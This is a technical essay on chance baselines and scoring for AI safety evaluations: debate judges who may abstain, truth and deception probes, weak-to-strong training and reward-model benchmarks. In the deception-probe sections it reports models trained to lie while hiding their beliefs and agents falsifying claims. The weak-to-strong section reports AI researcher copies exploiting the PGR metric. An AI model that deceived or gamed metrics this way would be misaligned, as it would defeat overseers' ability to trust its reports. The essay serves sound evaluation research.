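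The classical remedy is the scoring formula that Frary describes, which takes off 1/(m − 1) points for a wrong answer and gives zero for no answer. A blind guess among m options is right with probability 1/m, so its expected score is

1/m − [(m − 1)/m]·[1/(m − 1)] = 1/m − 1/m = 0.

Guessing then gains nothing on average. With two options the penalty is one point.

As Davis objected, test-takers with partial knowledge still do better by answering. On two-option questions, the judge's preferred answer always has a probability of at least 50 percent, so abstaining is never better than answering.

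Kalai and colleagues propose tying the penalty to a confidence threshold t that the instructions state. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the judge's preferred answer is right with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50 percent, three points for 75 percent and nine points for 90 percent. (The paper lists two points for 75 percent, but its formula gives three.) Setting t to 1/m gives the classical penalty, so the classical rule is the special case in which the threshold equals the chance level.

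Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold because the best policy depends on it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains could score higher or lower than one that rarely does, depending on the penalty the tester chose. If the threshold is stated, a model does best at every value by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. They call this behavioural calibration and suggest checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

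Experimenters cannot assume that a model judge will follow such an instruction. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train models on thresholds given in the prompt. The developers reported that the models did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a new training method intended to make models adapt to the threshold.

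### How abstention changes a reported gain

When judges can abstain, a protocol can change the score by making them more or less willing to answer. In this computed example, the unaided judge knows the answers to 40 percent of a set of two-option questions and declines the rest. One debate protocol persuades the judge to answer every question without teaching it anything. Another teaches it the answers to a further 20 percent of the questions, and it still declines the rest.

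| Judge | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered | Average score, 1-point penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Answers everything, no new knowledge | 70% | 70% | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Knows more, still cautious | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The useless protocol beats the useful one on the share of all questions answered correctly. Accuracy on answered questions shows no effect from the useful protocol and harm from the useless one. The one-point penalty ranks them correctly because blind guesses then score zero on average. The three-point penalty lowers the score of the judge who guesses, which is appropriate if a wrong verdict is much worse than a missing one.

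Khan and colleagues' 94 percent is an accuracy on answered questions, so it is not a six-point improvement on 88 percent in the way that a better debate would be. Whether dropping the doubtful judgments is worthwhile depends on the penalty. These scores are computed from their figures, counting dropped judgments as zero:

| Penalty for a wrong verdict | Keep every judgment | Drop those below 75% confidence |
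|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 3 points | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 9 points | −0.20 | 0.26 |

A three-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75 percent, so a well-calibrated judge would gain by declining every question on which its confidence was lower. These judges would lose slightly by doing so, because they were right on those questions more often than their confidence indicated.

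A study that allows abstention has to report how many questions the judges answered as well as how many they got right. Two protocols are easier to compare when judges answer the same share of questions under both, although they may still decline different questions. Experimenters can avoid choosing a penalty for wrong answers in advance by requiring an answer and a probability for every question. They can then apply any confidence threshold and still calculate ordinary accuracy, the Brier score and the log score from the same judgments.

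## Chance levels for probes

A probe gives each statement a score, and the experimenter uses a cutoff to turn the scores into verdicts. A worthless probe is expected to be right 50 percent of the time on a balanced true-or-false set, but common ways of training and testing probes can raise its accuracy well above that. A test set with more of one class than the other can do the same.

### How experimenters train and test a probe

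Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text. *How well do truth probes generalise?* follows the usual procedure of taking the activations at the last token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, and a larger sum means "more likely true". The weights define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far along that direction the text's activations lie.

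Most experimenters fit the weights to texts with known labels. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used datasets of 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive texts, split 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. The separate test set is essential because a probe often has more weights than training examples. Kumar's largest model has 5,376 activations per layer, so without limits on the weights, a probe could fit 1,200 training labels perfectly even if they were random.

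Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It completes each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No". It then subtracts the average activations for each ending, so that the probe does not simply detect the last word. The probe turns the remaining activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimizes the average of

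[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, so minimizing it keeps the probe from giving 50 percent every time. The probe's output depends on whether the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds one half, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. CCS is therefore a two-option judge that chooses between a statement and its negation.

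Across five models and ten datasets with balanced labels, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after a correction for favouring one answer, and probes trained on labels averaged 83.7 percent.

### Choosing which end means "true"

A CCS probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true satisfies the training conditions as well as a perfect one. Training can therefore find the right direction without determining which end means "true". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues scored the predictions on each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

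With this rule, nobody can score below 50 percent, so a guesser's average has to be higher than that. If X is the number of right guesses on n two-option questions, the expected score is

1/2 + E|X − n/2|/n, or roughly 1/2 + 0.4/√n.

When the better of a probe's two signs is chosen after scoring, a probe that guesses at random has an expected score of 59 percent on 20 questions, 54 percent on 100 and 52 percent on 400. Most of the test sets in the CCS study had 400 questions, so the choice would add about two points to the score of such a probe. A good probe gains almost nothing from it. For example, the expected score of a probe that is right 60 percent of the time rises by less than a tenth of a point on 100 questions.

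The rule has a much larger effect on a probe that is reliably wrong. If a probe is right on 30 percent of the questions, its reported accuracy is 70 percent. This fairly measures the information in the probe, but a user could benefit from it only by working out the sign without the test answers.

Burns and colleagues describe a way, in principle, to tell which of a probe's two classes is the true one without using labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite classes, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, so the class that contains the joint statement is the false one. A few labelled examples would also be enough to identify the classes. By calculation, 21 labelled statements would give the right sign about 97 percent of the time for a probe with 70 percent accuracy. If those statements came from outside the test set, a guesser's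 expected test score would stay at 50 percent.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of test items for setting a probe's sign can matter. The prompts included examples in which a character called Alice named the topic of a text correctly unless the text was about a company. Half of the test texts were about companies, so a probe that always predicted Alice's answer would have scored 50 percent overall with either sign. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the other texts and scored the two halves separately. They found that nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies.

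### Random directions that beat a coin toss

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured the accuracy of untrained CCS probes with random weights. He tested two models from the original study on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90 percent accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged 75 percent.

Sampling luck cannot explain a figure this high, because test items share features and a probe's errors are therefore not independent. Positive and negative film reviews, for example, may form two clusters in the space of activations. A random direction that happens to separate the clusters will get most of the reviews right or most of them wrong, and choosing the better sign turns either outcome into a high score. A guesser allowed to choose the better sign would average 75 percent on a test with only two or three independent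 questions.

Without the choice of sign, the average would be 50 percent, because each direction is as likely as its opposite and their accuracies add up to 100 percent. The 75 percent average therefore depends on both the clusters and the choice of sign.

Roger argues that researchers should compare CCS with random probes instead of a 50 percent baseline. Burns replied in a comment that going from 75 to 95 percent still cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random directions would do as well on most models and datasets. The choice of baseline matters more for weaker probes. Raising the baseline from 50 to 75 percent in the usual correction for guessing lowers the corrected score from 90 to 80 percent for a probe that scores 95 percent, and from 60 to 20 percent for a probe that scores 80 percent.

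A later test found no such effect in a different setting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions to classify prompts as coming from a test or from ordinary use, with 100 prompts of each kind. In all six models, the average AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer. The average would be near 0.5 by symmetry even if the effect were present, because the experiment did not choose signs afterwards. The narrow spread of scores is better evidence that the effect was absent, because clusters like those in the film reviews would have produced many scores far above and far below 0.5.

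High scores for random probes also suggest that the direction CCS finds isn't unique. Roger trained a series of CCS probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first probe for one model scored 92 percent and the second 91, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds.

A probe can also score at chance without guessing, because it has learned to detect an irrelevant feature reliably. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes and two other label-free methods learned to tell the two words apart, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent.

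Supervised probes need other baselines, since their labels fix the sign. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives each word an arbitrary label and checks whether a probe can learn the labels. It reports that a linear probe with 97.2 percent accuracy at identifying parts of speech also reached 71.2 percent on the arbitrary labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead trains the same kind of probe on 100 copies of the model with random weights. These copies have learned nothing about language, but their activations still carry information about the words in the input. In one of its tests, only probes on the middle layers of the real model did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

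### Picking the best of many layers

Experimenters rarely know in advance which layer of a model will work best, so they often train a probe on each one and report the highest score. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, studied the same problem with prompts and proposed comparing the best of t attempts with the best of t random guessers. The best guesser gets at most k of n questions right only if all t of them do. If F(k) is the probability that a single guesser gets at most k right, the expected best accuracy is

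(1/n) · Σ k·[F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t],

where the sum runs over every possible number of right answers. These computed values are for two-option questions.

| Independent attempts | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 32 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 80 | 62% | 56% | 54% |
| 480 | 65% | 58% | 55% |

If probes on 32 layers all performed at chance, the best would score about 60 percent on 100 questions. If the experimenter also chose the better sign for each layer, the best score would be about 62 percent.

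The same reasoning gives a significance test. A single guesser scores 62 percent or more on 100 questions about 1 percent of the time, but the best of 32 guessers does so 29 percent of the time. A score that looks convincing for a layer chosen in advance is therefore weak evidence when the layer was picked as the best of 32.

Yauney and Mimno applied their baseline to six language models on 16 tasks, taking the best of up to 200 prompts each time. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 cases. In 56 of those 255 (22 percent), it did no better than the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

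Neighbouring layers process similar information, so 32 layers count as fewer than 32 independent attempts, and 60 percent is probably too strict a baseline. An experimenter can account for this by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search many times. It is simpler to choose the layer on one set of questions and report its score on another, where a worthless probe has an expected score of 50 percent.

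*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used six training datasets and 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. The experimenters picked the best layer for each dataset by its AUROC on one set of examples, then validated those six probes in a fresh test alongside random ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) acknowledges a slight leak from test data, because its experimenters chose some settings by their scores on that data.

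Selecting a probe without using the answers does not cause this problem. Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest training loss, which depends only on the probe's probabilities. Selection also matters little when scores are very high. If the probes on 62 layers all had no predictive power, the best would have a calculated AUROC of about 0.57 on a test set the size of Kumar's. Kumar's best probes scored at least 0.998.

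### Uneven classes

Tests for deception often contain more honest cases than deceptive ones, which favours a detector that always answers "honest". This table compares such a detector with a useful probe at two cutoffs when 80 percent of the cases are honest. The values are computed assuming the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| Detector | Deceptive cases caught | Honest cases cleared | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
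|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "honest" | 0% | 100% | 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Probe, low cutoff | 70% | 80% | 78% | 75% | 0.83 |
| Probe, high cutoff | 37% | 96% | 84% | 66% | 0.83 |

At the low cutoff, the probe is less accurate than the detector that never raises an alarm. At the high cutoff, it is more accurate but misses nearly two thirds of the deceptive cases. Balanced accuracy is 50 percent for the detector that never raises an alarm, but a probe's balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff. AUROC depends on neither the cutoff nor the share of honest cases.

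### Why AUROC is a two-option score

AUROC is the area under a curve that an experimenter draws by lowering a cutoff step by step from above the highest score. Each point's height is the share of true statements that score above the cutoff, and its horizontal position is the share of false statements that do.

Suppose there are P true and N false statements and no two scores are equal. Each time the cutoff passes a true statement, the curve rises by 1/P. Each time it passes a false one, the curve moves right by 1/N and adds a strip to the area. The height of that strip is the share of true statements that scored higher than this false one. Adding up the strips gives

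AUROC = (number of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher)/(P·N).

The denominator is the number of possible pairs of one true and one false statement, so AUROC is the accuracy of a judge who sees a random pair and picks the statement with the higher score. If the two scores are equal, the judge tosses a coin, so a tie counts as half.

Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe classifies only three of the five statements correctly, because the true statement at 0.4 falls below the cutoff and the false one at 0.6 falls above it.

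An AUROC of 0.76 is thus comparable to a two-option accuracy of 76 percent, but not to an accept-or-reject accuracy of 76 percent. In the graded-evidence model, a debate judge who tells right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe does will judge at most 69 percent of single answers correctly on a balanced set. A researcher who compared that 69 percent with the probe's AUROC of 0.76 would wrongly conclude that the probe was better.

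AUROC is not exactly comparable with two-option accuracy either, because debate judges compare two answers to the same question, while AUROC mostly compares statements about different questions. If some subjects raise or lower a probe's scores regardless of truth, this lowers AUROC but doesn't affect comparisons within a question. If this effect has the same spread as the rest of the noise, a probe that picks the right answer within a question 76 percent of the time has a calculated AUROC of only 0.69. To compare a probe with a debate, an experimenter should score the probe on the same pairs of answers.

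An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. In four models, Kumar trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. Of the 24 results, 11 were below 0.5, and the lowest was 0.147. Reversing that probe would have given 0.853, but only someone with labels for the new dataset could have known to reverse it. The 24 results average 0.52. If Kumar had reversed every probe that scored below 0.5 after seeing the results, the average would have been 0.66.

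### Cutoffs that do not carry over

AUROC compares scores only with other scores from the same dataset, so it does not change if they all shift by the same amount. Suppose honest texts score 0 on average and deceptive ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff of 1 then gives a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, and the AUROC is 0.92. On a second dataset every score is three points higher, perhaps because the texts are written in a different style. The AUROC is still 0.92, but the old cutoff now flags nearly every text, honest or deceptive, and balanced accuracy falls to 51 percent.

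*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a real case that comes close to this. Its five probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on the original kind of data, and still had 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless items. But with the original cutoffs, the probes left only 1 to 22 of the 70 harmless items unflagged, so their balanced accuracy would have been only 51 to 66 percent even if they had caught every harmful item. Choosing new cutoffs on matched pairs helped, but the error rate in cross-validation was still 23 to 33 percent.

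The change in data can be as small as a change of wording. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that detect wrong answers to medical questions. With a fixed cutoff, accuracy was 64 to 74 percent on textbook wording and 54 to 68 percent on other styles, such as patients' language. The best cutoff differed between styles. For one of the models, Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on textbook wording had an AUROC of 0.73 on that wording and 0.67 to 0.75 on the other styles. Each fact appeared in one correct and one wrong version, so balanced accuracy and ordinary accuracy were the same.

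A probe's false alarm rate also depends on the kind of honest text in the test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that earlier deception probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. A cutoff that rarely flags factual answers could therefore raise many false alarms on creative writing.

### Deception probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of deception detectors differ in their share of deceptive cases and in the score they report. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared a judge that reads the model's written reasoning with two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions. They tested the detectors first on lies that a prompt had asked for and then on lies they had trained into 13 models. The table shows results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning, along with Kumar's.

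| Test | Share of deceptive cases | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, same dataset as in training | 50% | AUROC | 0.982 to 1.000 |
| Kumar, different dataset | 50% | AUROC | 0.147 to 0.874 |
| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | 50% | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained lies | 21% to 50% | Balanced accuracy | 0.50 to 0.65 |

The 21 percent is for one of the three sets of questions about trained lies, assuming each model answered all 190 questions in it. Each model would have had a reason to lie on only 40 of them, so a detector that always answered "honest" would have been 79 percent accurate. Its balanced accuracy would have been 0.50, the same as that of one of the three real detectors.

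A probe can have a balanced accuracy of 0.50 because its scores are uninformative, because its cutoff is badly placed, or because there was nothing to detect. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they claimed. A working lie detector should not flag a false claim that the model believes. The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own to state the hidden belief in their reasoning while denying it in their answers. The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on these models, but the design favoured it because the models were trained to reveal the belief there.

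*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a more varied set of falsehoods are highly effective in Cooney and colleagues' setting. The earlier probes may therefore have scored near chance because of how they were trained, not because the activations lacked the information. Kumar reached a similar conclusion about changes of style. Training on several styles raised the average AUROC on new styles to about 0.98, whereas probes without this training had fallen to chance on some styles in the largest model.

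Kumar's probes scored near-perfectly on familiar data, but between 29 and 41 percent of the texts labelled "deceptive" in one dataset contained the right answer, because the model had not followed the instruction to lie. The probes scored just as well on these texts as on real lies, so they may have detected the instruction rather than the lie.

The same study also reports the probe's AUROC minus that of a classifier given only the text. For the largest model the difference is 0.522, more than the 0.5 gap between chance and a perfect score. The text classifier scored below 0.5, which inflates the difference, as Kumar acknowledges.

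Some studies report recall, the share of deceptive cases that a detector catches. Recall alone has no chance level, because a detector that flags everything catches every case. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives recall at a cutoff of 0.5 alongside AUROC, and leaves limits on false alarms to later work. Other studies fix the false-alarm rate first, so their recall depends on setting the cutoff correctly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96 percent of cases with 1 percent false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, the figure fell to 73.2 percent, though a correction like this leaves AUROC unchanged.

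A probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools under pressure, a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the runs with falsification at a cutoff that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent at a cutoff that flagged 1 percent. If the scores for both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would give about 79 and 71 percent.

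The usefulness of such a detector also depends on how common deception is. Suppose a detector catches 57 percent of deceptive cases and flags 2 percent of honest ones. On a test where half the cases were deceptive, 97 percent of its alarms would be correct, but only 22 percent would be correct if one case in a hundred were deceptive. AUROC and balanced accuracy would be the same in both settings.

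## Weak supervisors whose labels are close to chance

In weak-to-strong training, developers fine-tune a strong model on a weaker model's labels, hoping it will become more accurate than those labels. A poor supervisor may get only 60 percent of binary labels right, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors and models up to the size of GPT-4 as stand-ins for systems that know more than people. (Burns also led the CCS study.) Their procedure has three steps:

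1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. Its test accuracy is W.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on these weak labels. Its test accuracy is S.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test accuracy, C, is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (S − W)/(C − W).

PGR is 0 when a student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels. Burns and colleagues hoped for values above 0 because a large model may already be able to do the task and need the labels only to identify which task it is.

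### Tasks and results in the original study

Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they showed the model one answer at a time and asked whether it was right. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the chance level was 50 percent for every dataset, however many options the original questions had.

The second task was to generate the best move in a chess puzzle. The third, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. A smaller experiment used image recognition.

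| Task | Chance level | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Language, yes or no | 50% | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess, generated move | Close to 0% | About 0 for the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps in model size |
| Reward modelling, two responses | 50% | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |
| Images, 1,000 categories | 0.1% | 0.42 and 0.58 for two students |

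The chance level does not explain these differences, since the language tasks and reward modelling have the same chance level but very different PGRs. Burns and colleagues list the reason for the differences as an open question.

They also tried to improve on plain fine-tuning. On the language tasks, they added a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In chess, training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels, helped. For reward modelling, fine-tuning on the responses themselves, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR.

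A positive PGR does not show that the weak labels helped, because PGR compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, not with the same model before fine-tuning. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than they had before fine-tuning.

### Why PGR needs no correction for guessing

Let g be the chance level. Correcting S and W for guessing and subtracting gives

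(S − g)/(1 − g) − (W − g)/(1 − g) = (S − W)/(1 − g).

In the same way, the denominator of PGR becomes (C − W)/(1 − g). The factor 1/(1 − g) cancels, so PGR stays the same. For example, accuracies of 60, 75 and 90 percent on two-option questions become 20, 50 and 80 percent after correction, and PGR is 0.5 in both cases.

In the know-or-guess model, PGR doesn't depend on the number of options either, because raw accuracy rises linearly with the share of known answers. The number of options does matter in the graded-evidence model, where d′ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the supervisor, student and ceiling give a PGR of about 0.43 with two options and 0.37 with four.

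PGR also depends on the metric used to calculate it. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments, calculated PGR from AUROC instead of accuracy. In the graded-evidence model, yes-or-no accuracies of 60, 75 and 90 percent correspond to AUROCs of about 0.64, 0.83 and 0.97. The same three models would have a PGR of 0.50 by accuracy and 0.58 by AUROC.

### Small gaps make PGR unstable

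Suppose the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 62.5 and the ceiling 65, so that PGR is 0.5. With about 1,070 test questions, each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the supervisor's and ceiling's scores were each one standard error too low and the student's was one too high, PGR would come out at 1.1. If all three errors were reversed, it would come out at −0.1.

The next table gives 95 percent intervals for a PGR of 0.5, assuming independent errors of this size and a supervisor with 60 percent accuracy. The intervals are computed with Fieller's method, which allows for error in both the numerator and denominator of a ratio.

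| Ceiling | Gap | 95% interval for PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 points | −0.80 to 1.80 |
| 70% | 10 points | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 80% | 20 points | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 90% | 30 points | 0.38 to 0.62 |

With a gap of 5 points, the student could be anywhere from worse than its supervisor to better than the ceiling. Narrowing the interval to 0.4 to 0.6 would take about 55,000 test questions. Testing all three models on the same questions helps, since some of their errors then cancel.

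Guessing is part of the reason the gap is so small, but correcting for it does not make PGR more precise. In the know-or-guess model, two-option scores of 60 and 65 percent correspond to knowing 20 and 30 percent of the answers. In free response the gap would be 10 points instead of 5, and the same number of questions would give an interval of 0.17 to 0.85 for PGR. The chance level therefore makes PGR less precise without changing its value.

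In the image experiment, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6 percent. One student reached 60.7 percent with a ceiling of 63.7, and the other reached 64.2 with a ceiling of 74.9. The second student gained almost twice as much accuracy but has the lower PGR, 0.42 against 0.58. The same calculation gives an interval of 0.35 to 0.48 for the second student and 0.41 to 0.75 for the first, so even 10,000 test images are not enough to clearly separate the two PGRs.

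### Random and systematic errors in the labels

If binary labels are wrong at random with probability e, a student with accuracy a agrees with them at a rate of

a·(1 − e) + (1 − a)·e.

The first term covers cases where the student and the label are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. When 40 percent of the labels are wrong, a student that is right 90 percent of the time agrees with only 58 percent of them. A perfect student would agree with 60 percent and a guessing student with 50 percent, a difference of only ten points.

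Agreement with the labels is therefore a poor measure of a student's quality. In these computed examples, 60 percent of the labels are correct and the ceiling is 90 percent.

| Student | Agrees with right labels | Agrees with wrong labels | Overall agreement | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0 |
| Learns half of the errors | 90% | 50% | 74% | 74% | 0.47 |
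| Learns none of the errors | 90% | 10% | 58% | 90% | 1 |

An experimenter who had only the weak labels and chose the student that agreed with them most would pick the worst of the three.

What a student learns from a weak supervisor depends largely on the pattern of the supervisor's errors. Suppose one supervisor has a 60 percent chance of labelling each question correctly. If 100 similar examples should all be labelled "true", the chance that most of them are labelled "false" is only about 2 percent. A student that looks for what such examples have in common can therefore learn the right rule, and more data makes it more reliable. A second supervisor is also right on 60 percent of the questions, but it is always right about some subjects and always wrong about the others. Its errors do not average out, so more data only teaches the student those errors more thoroughly.

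Both supervisors have a label accuracy of 60 percent, because accuracy depends only on how many labels are wrong, not on which ones. An experimenter could tell the supervisors apart by checking a sample of labels against the truth to see whether the errors cluster in certain kinds of question. The experimenter could also measure how often a student agrees with the supervisor's labels on new examples. If the errors were random, agreement could not exceed 60 percent on average, so higher agreement means that the student has learned some of the errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy after plain fine-tuning. Adding the confidence term reduced agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

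Burns and colleagues compared systematic and random label errors, using linear probes on a set of science questions. They first gave each supervisor only some of the activations that the student could use, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. These students improved little on their supervisors. They then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy, and the students became much more accurate than the labels. When they instead added random flips to one limited supervisor's labels, the student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

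Another test made the supervisor's errors as easy to copy as possible by adding its opinion to the end of every question. The students learned to defer to that opinion, much like the judges who believe every consultant, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

Students can also learn systematic errors gradually. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with the end of training, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

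Another option is to discard doubtful labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 percent of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when label accuracy was around 60 percent, but not when it was 70 to 80 percent.

### Follow-up studies in 2025 and 2026

Most later work has kept the metric. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same formula for PGR. *Trust Functions* (2026) extends the idea of discarding labels by using a predictor to estimate, from the weak model's internal activations, whether each label is correct. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the filtered labels matched and sometimes beat students trained on correct labels, which corresponds to a PGR of 1 or more.

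Filtering can make labels near chance much more accurate. For example, a filter that keeps 80 percent of the right labels and 30 percent of the wrong ones would raise label accuracy from 60 to 80 percent. But the filter has to catch systematic errors, which the supervisor may make with full confidence.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* treats PGR as a target to optimize. Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods, with small Qwen models as supervisor and student, and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic reports that the copies exploited the metric in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and argues that designing good evaluations is now the main bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared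 in production.

Picking the method with the highest PGR also inflates its measured PGR through luck, just as picking the best of many layers inflates a probe's score. Suppose 32 methods all recover exactly half of a 10-point gap, and each student's score has a standard error of 1.5 points. Even if the experimenter knows W and C exactly, the best of the 32 has an expected PGR of about 0.81. On a fresh test set, its expected PGR would be about 0.5.

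Other studies have changed the format or looked beyond average accuracy:

- In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), models learned to reason by reinforcement learning, with noisy rewards as one of the conditions. Models whose training reward rose slowly improved on new problems too, while those whose reward quickly levelled off had mostly memorized.
- *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses continuous confidence scores on two sets of human preferences. It warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong exactly where its supervisor has blind spots, which average accuracy does not show.
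- *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's calibration as well as its accuracy. It also advises against training the student for too long.

### Reward models with two or four responses

A reward model scores responses, and developers use these scores to train other models, so it is a supervisor too. It is usually trained on human or model preferences. *RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, so a random scorer gets 50 percent.

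In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) put one right response among three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25 percent. They wanted more room for improvement and more dependable scores on hard subsets, where models come close to guessing. On 160 prompts with precise instructions, one of the better reward models scored 35 percent, which is 2.9 standard errors above chance. With two responses per prompt, the equivalent score would be 57 percent in the know-or-guess model, which is 1.7 standard errors above chance, or 60 percent in the graded-evidence model, which is 2.5.

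Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark. Malik and colleagues also used new, harder prompts, so the extra responses may account for only part of the fall. We can use the two models of guessing to estimate roughly how large that part could be. This table compares four-option scores predicted from the pairs with the results for five of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested on both benchmarks.

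| Reward model based on | Pairs | Four responses | Know-or-guess prediction | Graded-evidence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89.3% | 69.5% | 84% | 77% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 68.5% | 76% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned only | 78.8% | 60.0% | 68% | 59% |
| The same, trained longer and faster | 77.0% | 49.8% | 66% | 57% |
| The same, trained on reversed preferences | 21.9% | 6.1% | −17% | 6% |

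The graded-evidence prediction is within about eight points of the actual score for all 17 models. The know-or-guess prediction is 7 to 16 points too high for the 16 models that scored above 50 percent on pairs, and it is impossible for the one that did not. If evidence is graded, the larger number of responses could explain most of the fall in their scores.

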